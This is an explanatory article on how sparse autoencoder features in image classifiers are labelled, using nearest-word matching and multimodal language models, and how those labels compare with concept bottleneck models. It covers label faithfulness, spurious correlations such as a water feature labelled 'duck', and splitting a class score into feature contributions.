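# Explaining Image Classifiers with Labelled Sparse Autoencoder Features, and How They Compare with Concept Bottleneck Models

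## Image classifiers, sparse autoencoders and concept bottleneck models

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bird species or aircraft types. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn the pixels into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and compute the class from the last list. The numbers are not labelled, so a person who sees the network choose "mallard" cannot tell what in the picture led to that choice.

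Sparse autoencoders and concept bottleneck models both try to explain an image classifier in words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the classifier's internal numbers as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active on any one image. People or other models then give each feature a short description, called its label. The designers of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) instead start with a fixed list of concepts that a person can recognise, such as "striped" or "has a hooked beak". They build the classifier to score those concepts and predict the class from the scores alone.

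### From pixels to class scores

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) started with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a network already trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection. Sharma trained it further on photographs of 70 aircraft families, after which it classified 92.2% of the test photographs correctly. The network's last stage divides the picture into a 7-by-7 grid and produces 768 numbers for each square. Averaging over the squares gives one list of 768 numbers for the whole picture, called the activation vector. Each position in the vector is a unit. A final layer turns the vector into a score for each of the 70 families.

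In the usual design the final layer is linear. For an activation vector $x$, the score of class $c$ is

$$s_c = w_c \cdot x + b_c$$

where $w_c$ holds one weight per unit and $b_c$ is a constant. The class with the highest score wins. Everything before this layer is the backbone. Researchers often take an existing backbone, leave it unchanged and fit only a new linear layer to its activation vectors. Such a classifier is a linear probe, and it is the usual reference point for how much accuracy an interpretable method gives up.

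Since the score is a sum of products, anyone can sort the products by size to see which units raised the score for, say, "A330". The sorted list would explain the decision if every unit stood for something nameable. Some units do, such as those in an earlier classifier, InceptionV1, for which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave seven arguments in *Zoom In* that they detect curves. But the same network has a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The three share no hidden property. When the researchers generated images to excite the unit as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A unit with several unrelated meanings is called polysemantic. If this one adds two points to a class score, the list doesn't show whether a cat or a car was responsible.

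The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. On this account, a network represents more properties of its input than it has units, so it cannot have a separate unit for each. It instead represents each property as a direction in activation space, which is a particular combination of units. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$.

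Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to store five properties in two dimensions and varied how often each property occurred. When the properties were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

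This arrangement causes interference between properties. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. If the properties are rare, neighbours seldom occur together and a threshold can filter out the interference. If they are common, the interference adds up, and several different mixtures could have produced the same vector. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents superposition as a hypothesis, and as a consequence of architectures that permit it rather than something inevitable in deep networks.

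### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation vector is a mixture of a few directions from a long list, one can hope to recover the list. There is some mathematical encouragement for this: work on compressed sensing shows that one can often reconstruct a vector with few non-zero entries from its projection into fewer dimensions. An SAE tries to learn the list from examples. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder and a decoder:

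$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector from the backbone and $z$ is a much longer vector with one entry per feature. Sharma, for example, used 8,192 features for vectors of 768 numbers. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive, at zero, or active at some positive strength. The decoder rebuilds the original vector as $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants $b$ to make the following loss small:

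$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error to accept in return for fewer and weaker activations.

The decoder equation can also stand as a sum over features:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

The dictionary vector of feature $j$, written $d_j$, is the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. It is the direction added to the rebuilt activation whenever the feature is active. The encoder determines which images activate the feature. Training links the encoder and the dictionary vector only through the reconstruction, so a label can fit the images that activate the feature better than it fits the direction the feature adds, or the reverse.

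The loss has no term for words, classes or human judgement, so an SAE can be trained on images alone, but its features may not be ones that people can understand. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited features could give every activation vector its own feature. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active feature per input, but capture no structure. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a long dictionary, nearly perpendicular dictionary vectors and few active features are at most necessary for understandable features, and do not guarantee them. Sharma's SAE accounted for 99.78% of the variance in the test activations, but several of its features were still polysemantic.

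### Ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty grows with the size of the activations as well as their number, so training shrinks even the activations that the reconstruction needs. Training can also lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, because halving every activation and doubling every dictionary vector halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each dictionary vector at one. Newer designs mostly drop the L1 penalty.

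A TopK SAE, the design that Gao and colleagues favour, keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error, usually with a small extra term to reduce dead features, which have stopped activating on any input. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features in large SAEs were dead without countermeasures. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies the TopK design to activations from a frozen image model and adds two sparsity penalties before the selection step.

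A fixed $k$ gives a photograph of empty sky as many active features as one of a crowded market. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that $k$ becomes the average number of active features per input. On activations from the language model GPT-2 Small, some inputs had a single active feature and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so that the result for one input no longer depends on the other inputs in its batch.

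In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give each feature its own threshold. Their JumpReLU function sets activations below the feature's threshold $\theta_j$ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. An ordinary ReLU SAE can suppress weak false activations only by lowering the encoder's constant, which also shrinks the true ones. The penalty in a JumpReLU SAE is the L0 norm, the number of active features. This number does not change when a threshold moves by a tiny amount, so it provides no gradient for training. The researchers therefore substitute an approximate derivative in a narrow window around each threshold.

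Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B at least as well as TopK SAEs with equally many active features, but that features from the two designs scored similarly for interpretability in human ratings and automated tests. The BatchTopK experiments measured reconstruction and did not test interpretability. I would not assume that better reconstruction makes features easier to interpret and label. Both sets of results also come from language models rather than image classifiers.

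Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, which directly affects labels. An SAE can activate fewer features by using one specific feature in place of two general ones, so training for sparsity favours specific features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes three results. In feature splitting, a general feature such as "punctuation mark" is replaced by separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. In feature composition, "red" and "triangle" merge into "red triangle". In feature absorption, a general feature remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. In the paper's example, a feature for female names and words stopped responding to "Lily" once the SAE had a separate feature for that name. A label like "female words" would then fit everything that activates the feature,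 but would wrongly imply that "Lily" activates it too.

Their design orders the features and cuts the list at several lengths. The first stretch of features must rebuild the activation alone, then a longer stretch that includes it, and so on up to the full dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\big\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of cut-off lengths and the last term discourages dead features. Early features have to be general, because some of the reconstructions use them without the later ones. Nesting does not itself limit how many features are active, so it has to be combined with one of the other devices. The researchers used BatchTopK for their larger language-model experiments. Nesting reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse.

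### One vector per image, or one per patch

An SAE for an image model can be trained on two kinds of vector. Many backbones output a single vector for the whole image, and most SAEs for image models have used that. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), for instance, trained its SAE on one vector per image. A feature of such an SAE can represent a property of the whole scene, such as fog, but its activation does not show where in the image the evidence is.

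The alternative is to train the autoencoder on the vectors for separate patches, before the network pools them. Sharma did this, so each photograph supplied 49 training vectors, and the features could be as local as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. The localisation is coarse, since each patch covers a good part of an aircraft. One feature responded only on Boeing 737s, mainly to the rear landing gear and sometimes to the area around the engine.

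Patch features must be combined across patches to describe a whole image. Chiaburu and colleagues take the highest activation of each feature over all patches. This is a sensible way to check whether a feature occurs anywhere in the image, but it is less suitable for explaining a class score in a network like Sharma's, which averages over the patches. Multiplying each feature's average activation by its dictionary vector and adding the results gives the averaged reconstruction, whereas doing the same with the maximum activations does not.

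### CLIP

Much of the work on labelled features uses CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for texts, which both output vectors in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs. To classify an image without any training on the specific classes, CLIP can encode the image and the name of each class, and the class whose name is nearest to the image is chosen. On ImageNet, this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

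The dictionary vectors of an SAE trained on CLIP's image vectors lie in the same space as CLIP's encoded words, so one can find the word nearest to each. That word may name something that tends to go with a scene rather than something visible in it, because CLIP was trained to match pictures with text that people had put beside them, and such text names both.

### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the rival approach its current form. The first part of the model, $g$, maps an image to a short list of concept scores $\hat{c} = g(x)$, where $x$ now stands for the image. The second part, $f$, maps those scores to the prediction $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$ and has no other access to the image. In one of the paper's two tasks, the model had to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and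 beak shape, with a single linear layer from attributes to species. In the other, it graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical findings, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

The two parts can be trained separately, sequentially or jointly, with joint training minimizing a weighted sum of concept and prediction errors. The constraint had little effect on accuracy. On the bird task, the jointly trained CBM had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and 24.0% for a CBM whose parts were trained separately. On the knee task, the CBMs were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

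The larger promise was that a person could inspect and correct the concept scores. If a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the x-ray, she can change that one score and let the model recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the true values. Correcting two of the ten findings cut the typical error in the knee grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, but the researchers acknowledge that these results are optimistic because they had assigned attributes by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as black-winged.

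All of this depends on each concept score tracking the concept it is named after, as Koh and colleagues state. When they trained a knee model jointly with too little weight on the concepts, replacing its scores with the true values made its grades slightly less accurate. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) traced concept scores back to the image and concluded that they did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful there. The original design also needs people to annotate concepts for the training images, which later "label-free" versions avoid by using language models and CLIP.

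### A feature for water with the label "duck"

Suppose an SAE on a bird classifier has a feature labelled "duck" that is active on ponds, rivers and open sea, with or without a bird, and inactive on dry land. The feature adds substantially to the score for "mallard", and setting it to zero lowers that score.

The feature corresponds to one concept, water. A person who looked through the images that activate it would recognize the concept at once.

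Label faithfulness is the degree to which a label is true of the images that activate the feature and false of the images that don't. The label here fails on both counts, because an empty lake activates the feature and a duck on a lawn does not.

Explanation fidelity is the degree to which the features in an explanation account for what the classifier computed. The explanation is faithful with respect to this feature because the feature raised the score by the stated amount, regardless of its label.

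So an explanation that reads "mallard, because of: duck" can be numerically accurate and still mislead. The reader would conclude that the classifier had detected the bird, when it had detected the pond, and would expect it to do equally well with a mallard on grass. Bird classifiers do rely on scenery. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the CBMs misclassified between 48% and 50%.

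Mistakes like labelling a water feature "duck" can happen simply because the right word is missing from the vocabulary. Rao and colleagues named each feature after the word nearest to its dictionary vector in CLIP's space. One of their features responded to arch bridges and another to suspension bridges. When they removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, the labels became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with a well-known bridge of the matching type. The features themselves had not changed, so each was as consistent as before.

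Ordinary photographs may not expose such an error, because ducks and water usually appear together. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, warn that a feature can correlate with an attribute it does not encode, through the attribute's background or whatever tends to accompany it. They therefore compare pairs of images that differ in only one attribute, which for the water feature would mean the same pond with and without the duck.

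The answers to these questions can differ in other ways too. The unit that responds to both cats and cars fails the first test, and no short label for it could be wholly right. A water feature labelled "water" passes the first two, but it explains nothing about a class whose score it does not affect. A whole list of well-labelled features can also lack fidelity, because an SAE never reconstructs the activation exactly and the part it misses may matter. Gao and colleagues replaced activations in the language model GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE. On a scale where deleting the activations scores 0% and leaving them intact scores 100%, the model with the reconstructions scored 98.2%. By a stricter measure, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

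The class layer of a CBM receives only the concept scores, so a complete list of the scores and their weights accounts for the prediction by construction. But the score named "webbed feet" may track water, or some other clue to the species that leaked into it during training, instead of webbed feet.

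## How a feature gets its label

A trained SAE's features have numbers instead of names. To label a feature, a researcher can look at the images that activate it or at its dictionary vector, but neither is conclusive. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* that a feature active on pictures of dogs could stand for dogs in general, one breed, or even an action.

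SAEs have thousands of features, so researchers automate the labelling. One common method looks for the word whose CLIP encoding is closest to the feature. Another shows example images to a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, and asks it what the feature responds to. Researchers can apply both methods to the water feature from the mallard example, which should be labelled "water" rather than "duck".

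### Matching the feature to a word

Rao and colleagues call their method DN-CBM, short for Discover-then-Name. In the main version they trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the output vectors of a CLIP image encoder, using a large collection of web photographs. They then took the 20,000 most frequent English words as a vocabulary and ran each one through CLIP's text encoder. Feature $j$ gets the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its dictionary vector:

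$$\text{label}(j) = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \; \cos\big(d_j,\, T(v)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $T(v)$ is CLIP's encoding of the word $v$. The paper's formula has arg min, which would pick the least similar word, but according to the text, the word should have the highest similarity. Sweta Mahajan, a co-author of the paper, repeated the error in a 2026 summary of the work.

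If only one feature is active, the decoder of this SAE outputs a multiple of that feature's dictionary vector. The dictionary vector is therefore roughly what CLIP would produce for an imaginary picture containing only that feature. CLIP's training pulled each picture's vector towards its caption's, so the nearest word should be one that CLIP associates with captions for such a picture. The formula uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector, so it doesn't matter how strongly the feature is active.

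The comparison uses no images, so the method takes little compute. The same labels can then be used for any classification task. Many of the labels look right. Rao and colleagues show features whose dictionary vectors lay close to the words "turquoise", "striped", "fog", "sunglasses" and "asleep". The images that activate the "asleep" feature show different species sleeping.

For the water feature, the procedure compares one vector with 20,000 others. If the closest words were "lake" at 0.31, "duck" at 0.30 and "water" at 0.28 (invented numbers), the label would be "lake", which is wrong for the open sea but not badly misleading. A small change in the dictionary vector would make the label "duck". Such a change is plausible because training fits the vector to whatever helps rebuild the images that activate the feature. If many of those images show ducks, and no other feature accounts for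 the ducks, the vector can absorb part of the direction for "duck". The feature would still be active on every empty lake, because the encoder determines when it is active. A reader who saw only the label "duck" would not know that "lake" had come second by 0.01.

### What the vocabulary can and cannot express

The method can only assign labels from its vocabulary. Rao and colleagues found pairs of features that had the same label but responded to visibly different things. For example, the features for arch bridges and suspension bridges were both labelled as bridges, and two other features were both labelled "tree". When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each bridge feature got the matching label. The labels of the tree features likewise changed to "christmas tree" and "tree in field".

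Removing words had the opposite effect. Without "tree", the labels became "ornaments" and "branches", much as the labels of the bridge features had become "prague" and "lisbon". Ornaments are visible in pictures of Christmas trees, so that label would be incomplete but not absurd. "Prague" would be worse, because it would lead a reader to think that the classifier recognises a city.

The experiment covers only a few chosen pairs, so it doesn't measure how many of the 8,192 labels a larger vocabulary would improve. The remedy is also somewhat circular, because somebody has to look at the images first to know that "arch bridge" belongs on the list. The alternative is to add a very large number of phrases and accept that some features will get wrong labels. Rao and colleagues suggest that users could choose a coarser or finer vocabulary to suit the task.

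A list of frequent English words also contains many that don't describe anything visible. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, ran DN-CBM on specialised images and printed the labels of the features that contributed most to its predictions. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, a grey bird with a black mask, the labels were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". For a melanoma they were "magnesium" and "ted". De Santis and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and two examples say little about the average label. Rao and colleagues do acknowledge, however, that their SAE, which had learned from general web photographs, lacked fine-grained features such as the body parts of birds. The rule gives each feature the SAE does have a word from the list, even if none fits, which would explain labels like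 these.

Rao and colleagues found that labels tended to be less accurate when the similarity score was low, meaning that even the nearest word was far from the dictionary vector. The instructions for their user study give the example of a feature labelled "specified", whose images have no clear common theme. One could leave features below a cut-off score unlabelled, but this would not catch "prague" if the city's name happened to lie close to the dictionary vector.

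### Using activations instead of the dictionary vector

Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng designed an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect, to label the individual units of a network. It also chooses from a list of words, but it compares patterns of activation across a set of images, looking for a word that CLIP matches with the same images that activate the unit. Rao and colleagues used it to label individual units as a baseline, with the same 20,000 words.

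Four photographs are enough to tell whether "water" or "duck" is the better label for the water feature: a duck on a pond, an empty lake, a duck on a lawn and a car park. The feature is active on the pond and the lake. CLIP should match "water" with the same two pictures and "duck" with the pond and the lawn, so "water" is the better match. The choice of label depends on the images as well as the list of candidate labels. If the collection had no empty lakes and no ducks on lawns, "water" and "duck" would produce the same pattern, and the choice between them would be close to arbitrary.

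Matching activations also works with backbones other than CLIP. The DN-CBM formula requires the dictionary vectors and the word vectors to lie in the same space, which they don't for an ordinary classifier. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto) addresses this by fitting a linear map, plus a constant, that takes the classifier's vector for an image as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. Its method, TEXTER, finds the six features that contributed most to a prediction and generates an artificial image that activates them strongly. It then passes this image through the classifier and the map, and picks the nearest descriptions in CLIP's space.

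The artificial image is meant to leave out whatever the classifier did not use. In one of the paper's examples, an older method that translates the whole photograph explains the prediction "cat" with the word "cushions", while TEXTER explains it with "whisker spots". To check whether the artificial images preserved the basis of the prediction, Yamauchi and colleagues ran the classifier on them. A vision transformer gave the original class to 99% of the images made from SAE features, but to only 11% of those made from the network's own units. With ResNet-50, an older design, the share was slightly lower for SAE features (83%) than for the network's own units (92%).

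TEXTER describes the six features together, so it does not label each one. By default, its vocabulary for each image has 130 candidate descriptions. A language model writes 100 of them given only the name of the predicted class, and a multimodal model writes the other 30 from the image. For a mallard, the 100 would presumably be about green heads and yellow bills. If the classifier had relied on the pond, the right description might be available only if the multimodal model had mentioned the water.

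*Sparse CLIP* (2026) avoids the translation problem in another way. It uses a CLIP model that was itself trained to have sparse features, and whose text encoder activates the same features as its image encoder. Each feature can therefore be named after the words that activate it most, out of 98,619 words entered one at a time. The paper reports that, for most features, these words agree closely with the images that activate the feature most. The method is attractive for anyone willing to use that model, but it doesn't help to explain an existing classifier.

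### Asking a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model can write a phrase of its own, so no list of words limits it. De Santis and colleagues use one in their method, M-CBM (Mechanistic CBM), which works with any backbone. They first discard features that are almost never active, and then label each remaining feature in these steps:

1. They select 10 training images that activate the feature most strongly.
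2. In each one they highlight the region that contributed most. To find it, they take the backbone's grid of activations and weight it by the feature's dictionary vector.
3. They add 10 images that do not activate the feature. Half are random, and half are the ones most similar to the activating images.
4. They ask GPT-4.1, a multimodal model from OpenAI, for a concise description of what the feature responds to. It may not use the name of a class, and they repeat the request if it does.
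5. They compare all the resulting labels with a text-embedding model and merge those whose cosine similarity is above 0.98.

Labelling took 10 to 20 seconds and cost about 2 US cents per feature. The ImageNet model ended up with 2,648 concepts, so its labels cost more than 50 dollars. A later step, in which GPT-4.1 marked each concept as present or absent in about a thousand images, cost seven times as much. For that reason, De Santis and colleagues kept their SAEs relatively small, with at most four features per backbone unit.

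The labels are much more specific than single words. For the same shrike that DN-CBM had associated with "kramer" and "flea", the main labels were "black mask across eyes", "gray body with white underparts" and "white wingbars on gray wings". But a longer label can be less accurate than a vague one. One label for skin lesions includes irregular dark blotches, asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation. If the feature responds only to the dark colour, most of that label is false.

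The similar images in step 3 separate a feature from its usual surroundings. For the water feature, the ten activating images might all show ducks on ponds. Random non-activating images, such as a sparrow on a branch, would rule out neither "duck" nor "water". The similar images would include a duck standing on grass, which would rule out "duck". The highlighting should also help if it covers the water but not the bird. GPT-4.1 might then answer "calm water surface".

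It could also answer "duck swimming on water", particularly if the highlighted region included part of the bird. That label fits all ten activating images and none of the other ten. A picture of an empty lake would expose the error, but every picture in a bird classification dataset contains a bird. The strongest activations also can't show what the feature does when it is only weakly active, and the choice of images measurably affects label quality (discussed below).

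The ban on class names prevents useless explanations, such as attributing the prediction "mallard" to a feature labelled "mallard". But it can make a label inaccurate when a feature responds to only one class. GPT-4.1 must then describe some visible part, perhaps "glossy green head", which is false of the brown females that also activate the feature. In a dataset of species, the ban would still allow "duck", which is not the name of a species.

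DN-CBM leaves the two bridge features with the same label, so a reader may see "bridge" twice in an explanation and not know why. M-CBM merges features with nearly identical labels into one concept, which avoids the repetition but discards any real difference that the labels failed to express. How much this matters depends on the model that writes the labels. When De Santis and colleagues repeated the procedure with the open-weight model InternVL3.5, the labels were more generic and more alike, and the number of concepts fell from 278 to 195 for birds, from 73 to 38 for skin lesions, and from 2,648 to 1,768 for ImageNet. They had also replaced the embedding model used to decide which labels to merge while keeping the threshold at 0.98, so that change may account for part of the drop.

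De Santis and colleagues call the finished label a hypothesis about the feature, and they train a new detector for the named concept instead of using the feature's own activation.

### Describing first and summarising afterwards

In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) split the labelling between two models. Their method, PCBM-ReD, takes the 20 images that activate a feature most strongly and has a multimodal model (Llama 3.2, with 11 billion parameters) describe them one at a time, in two stages. For birds, they first prompt the model for the species and all the visual features that lead to that conclusion, then for a short summary of the bird's appearance that leaves out the species.

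A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then processes the 20 descriptions, ordered by activation strength, and generates ten candidate concepts without access to the images. In a separate step it scores each candidate from 1 to 10, and Gong and colleagues keep those that score above 6. According to the scoring prompt, concepts should be visible, detailed and able to distinguish between classes, and should not rely on shortcuts such as unrelated background.

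Language models that invent concepts for a class without looking at any images often produce non-visual ones. For example, one explanation for a foxglove in Gong and colleagues' survey of volunteers included "used in medicinal teas and tinctures". PCBM-ReD's filter removes such phrases by requiring concepts to be visible, and in this respect the method is stricter than a nearest-word search.

But the filter selects for usefulness, so it can reject a true label. For the water feature, the multimodal model receives 20 photographs of ducks with nothing highlighted, and the prompts direct its attention to the bird. Most of the descriptions will be about plumage and bills, and there are no non-activating images to show that plumage is irrelevant. Even if "calm water" becomes one of the ten candidates, the scoring model has instructions to mark it down as background. The surviving candidates would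 describe ducks, and a user whose classifier depended on water would not learn that from the labels.

Gong and colleagues use the original feature only as a source of candidate concepts. They encode the surviving phrases with CLIP, choose a subset that can jointly rebuild the image vectors, and express each image in terms of that subset. The phrases are therefore not labels in the strict sense, and the bias against background affects which concepts are available without giving a false name to a feature still in use.

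The method also depends on how well the models can describe the subject. Gong and colleagues say that general-purpose models may struggle to describe skin tumours in the specific terms required. Volunteers also rated the explanations for food photographs below those of an older method that uses concepts from a language model alone. The researchers think this is probably because it is hard to describe a cooked dish without naming it. Names sometimes appear in the concepts anyway. One of the top concepts for the class "passion flower" was "unique corona structures of Passiflora genus", which includes the Latin name of the plant's genus.

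### Showing the model where to look

An image contains many things, and a feature may respond to one small part. M-CBM highlights that part, while PCBM-ReD does not. Some evidence suggests that marking the region improves descriptions. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features to locate distinctive body parts in photographs of insects and their relatives, then drew a box around each region before asking a multimodal model to describe it. Three experts rated 30 descriptions from each version of the method on a five-point scale. With three photographs per prompt, the average rating was 3.15 without boxes and 3.91 with them.

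For example, given three whole photographs of the species *Agyneta straminicola*, the model described the head, thorax, abdomen and legs in turn. With the boxes, it wrote: "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented." With only one photograph in the prompt, the model was more likely to include incidental details of that specimen. Pahuja and colleagues wanted accurate descriptions of the animals and did not try to give each feature one fixed label. The experts therefore judged whether a description was accurate and plausible, not whether the feature responded to the leg's colour, its segments or just its thinness.

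A more drastic option is to show the labelling model only the patches that activate the feature. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) studied features inside LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. Like earlier researchers, they took the five images with the highest average activation and blacked out all but the activating patches. They argue that this removes too much context, since a patch of brown fur on a black background could belong to many things. To make up for this, they gave the labelling model the question and answer that accompanied each image in the dataset.

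They then used CLIP to check whether a label fitted the images it came from better than the other labels did. With the extra text, the correct label ranked first for 45% of features, compared with 15% for the earlier method. This is a large improvement, but the new method also produced far fewer visual labels (602 against 1,391, counting those that applied to text as well), which may make it easier for a label to rank first. The question and answer can also mention an object that is in the picture but is unrelated to the feature.

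Marks added to an image can affect how a model interprets it. De Santis and colleagues found that several M-CBM labels for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, which made little sense as a sign of a mole. They think the highlighting was probably the cause. It slightly changed the appearance of the skin around the mole, which was the region of interest in these images, and GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the change. Lanza and colleagues had a similar problem when they scored their labels with CLIP. Black masks over the inactive patches made the scores unreliable, so for that step they blurred the patches instead.

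Highlighting also assumes that a patch's activation reflects what is in that patch. Kravets and colleagues tested this in a model that passes image patches to a language model. For features whose labels name an object, they checked whether the patch with the highest activation lay inside the box drawn around that object. It did 93% of the time with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, but 20% of the time with CLIP. In CLIP, a background patch could activate the "cat" feature because a cat appeared elsewhere in the image. CLIP did better with larger language models but remained well behind DINOv2. Boxes or masks based on CLIP patches could therefore direct a labelling model to the wrong part of the image.

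### Borrowing labels from a language model

Kravets and colleagues avoid labelling visual features by reusing the labels of text features. Other researchers have trained SAEs on language models and published labels for the features in Neuronpedia, an online catalogue. In a system that combines an image encoder with a language model, a small linear layer converts each image patch into a vector that the language model can process. Kravets and colleagues trained this layer with an additional loss, the squared error that an existing text SAE makes when it reconstructs the converted patches. The layer thereby learns to produce vectors that the text features can represent, so a patch that shows a dog should activate a feature already labelled "dog".

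They used a language model to judge how often the most active labels matched something in the image, and adding the extra loss more than tripled that rate on average. Reusing the text labels avoids relabelling, which they estimate would take about half a million requests for a small language model's text SAE. They assume that a label written for text still holds when an image activates the feature. The approach applies to models that describe images in words, so it does not directly explain a classifier with a fixed list of classes.

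### Things that appear together

None of these methods fully solves the problem of attributes that occur together in photographs. Rao and colleagues' feature "plane" was active on a picture of an airport terminal, and they expect correlations learned by CLIP to generally carry over into the features. They also trained a classifier to separate waterbirds from landbirds and kept the five most important features for each class. For waterbirds, the labels were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". The "canoeing" feature seems similar to the water feature. It probably responds to lakes and rivers but was named after something people do on them.

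A multimodal model has a better chance of noticing such an error, because it can compare pictures with and without the feature. But it is limited to the pictures in the collection. If canoes and water appear only together in them, the labels "canoe", "water" and "canoe on water" fit equally well, and even a more capable model would have no further evidence for choosing between them. One way to get new evidence is to change the feature's activation and describe the effect, as *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) does.

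## From labelled features to an explained prediction

To understand why a classifier chose "mallard", a reader needs to know both the features' labels and how much each feature added to the score for that class. These contributions are easiest to calculate when an existing classifier has a linear last layer and the SAE has been trained to reconstruct the activation vector that enters that layer.

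### Splitting up a class score

The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ differs from the true activation vector $x$ by a remainder, $\varepsilon$:

$$x = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j + \varepsilon$$

Putting this into the class score $s_c = w_c \cdot x + b_c$ gives

$$s_c = \sum_j z_j\,(w_c \cdot d_j) \;+\; (w_c \cdot b_{\text{pre}} + b_c) \;+\; w_c \cdot \varepsilon$$

The sum has one term for each active feature. $w_c \cdot d_j$ is the feature's weight for class $c$, which is the same for every image. The bracketed expression is constant for each class. The last term is the part of the score that comes from what the SAE failed to reconstruct.

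Suppose three features are active on a photograph of a mallard, with the labels "water", "green head" and "grass". Their activations are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and their weights for "mallard" are 0.8, 0.3 and -0.4. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of 1.6, 0.3 and -0.2, which add up to 1.7. If the classifier's score is 2.0 and the constants are zero, 0.3 is unexplained.

That is only 15% of the score, but it is as much as "green head" contributed, and it could have decided the outcome. Suppose the runner-up was "gadwall", another duck, with a score of 1.9 that the features account for in full. The classifier would still have chosen "mallard" by 2.0 to 1.9, but the listed features alone would put "gadwall" ahead by 1.9 to 1.7. An explanation of why one class beat another should therefore use the difference between their weight vectors in place of $w_c$, and compare the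 remainder with the margin between the two scores instead of the whole score.

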